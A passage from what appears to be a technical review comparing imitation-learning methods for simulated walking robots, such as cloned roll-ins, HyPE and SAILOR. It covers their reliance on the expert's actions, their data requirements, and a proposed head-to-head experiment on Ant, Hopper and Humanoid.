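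A 50-step recording contains only 43 overlapping examples of an eight-step plan, so the clone would be weak, and its first episodes would mostly give the model data on how the robot falls. SAILOR has an advantage here because it improves the clone during training, whereas roll-ins use the same clone throughout.

### How the methods compare

Every method in the next table can begin each real episode from the normal start. A full demonstration of a walking robot contains up to 1,000 pairs.

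| Method | How it uses the expert's actions | Dependence on the clone's quality | Smallest expert dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned roll-ins (Espinosa-Dice and colleagues) | To train the clone | High: it must reach useful states | 50 pairs |
| HyPE (Ren and colleagues) | To train the critic and policy | None | 5 demonstrations |
| Expert replay and Q bootstrapping (Wu and Choudhury) | To train the critic and policy, and in value targets | None | 16 demonstrations |
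| Pessimistic IRL (Wu and colleagues) | To decide which actions to trust | None directly, but some versions copy actions | About 64 demonstrations on the walking robots |
| Cloning penalty in recorded states (Ren and colleagues) | As a direct target | Moderate: it fails if copying is misleading | 5 demonstrations |
| HyPER (Ren and colleagues) | To train the dynamics model | None | 5 demonstrations, with poor results |
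| SAILOR (Jain and colleagues) | To train the clone and the model | High at first, then lower as the clone improves | About 20 demonstrations in the scaling test |

All these methods need the expert's actions, which FILTER with real resets does not. They also assume that the learner's robot has the same dynamics as the expert's. If the learner's robot has heavier legs, the same torques lead to different next states, so a critic or model trained on the recordings makes some wrong predictions. A cloned roll-in avoids this error because the learner's robot carries out every action.

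Cloned roll-ins are the only method in the table tested on less than one full demonstration. That test compared them with MM and cloning but not with HyPE, pessimism or a learned model. None of the other papers includes cloned roll-ins. The five-demonstration experiment comes closest to a fair comparison with few demonstrations, but it ran FILTER with resets instead of a clone. Sanjiban Choudhury co-wrote all five experimental papers in the table, so the evidence comes largely from one group of collaborators.

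The missing experiment would be easy to set up, because Espinosa-Dice and colleagues built on the code that already contains HyPE. It could compare MM, cloned roll-ins, HyPE and the cloning penalty using the same 50 pairs on Ant, 600 on Hopper and 100 on Humanoid. Humanoid would be the most informative, since roll-ins gave no observable benefit there. If HyPE sped up learning on Humanoid, the 100 pairs would contain useful information that the clone failed to capture. Adding the real resets that the original test left out would show whether that information lay in the expert's states or in its actions.
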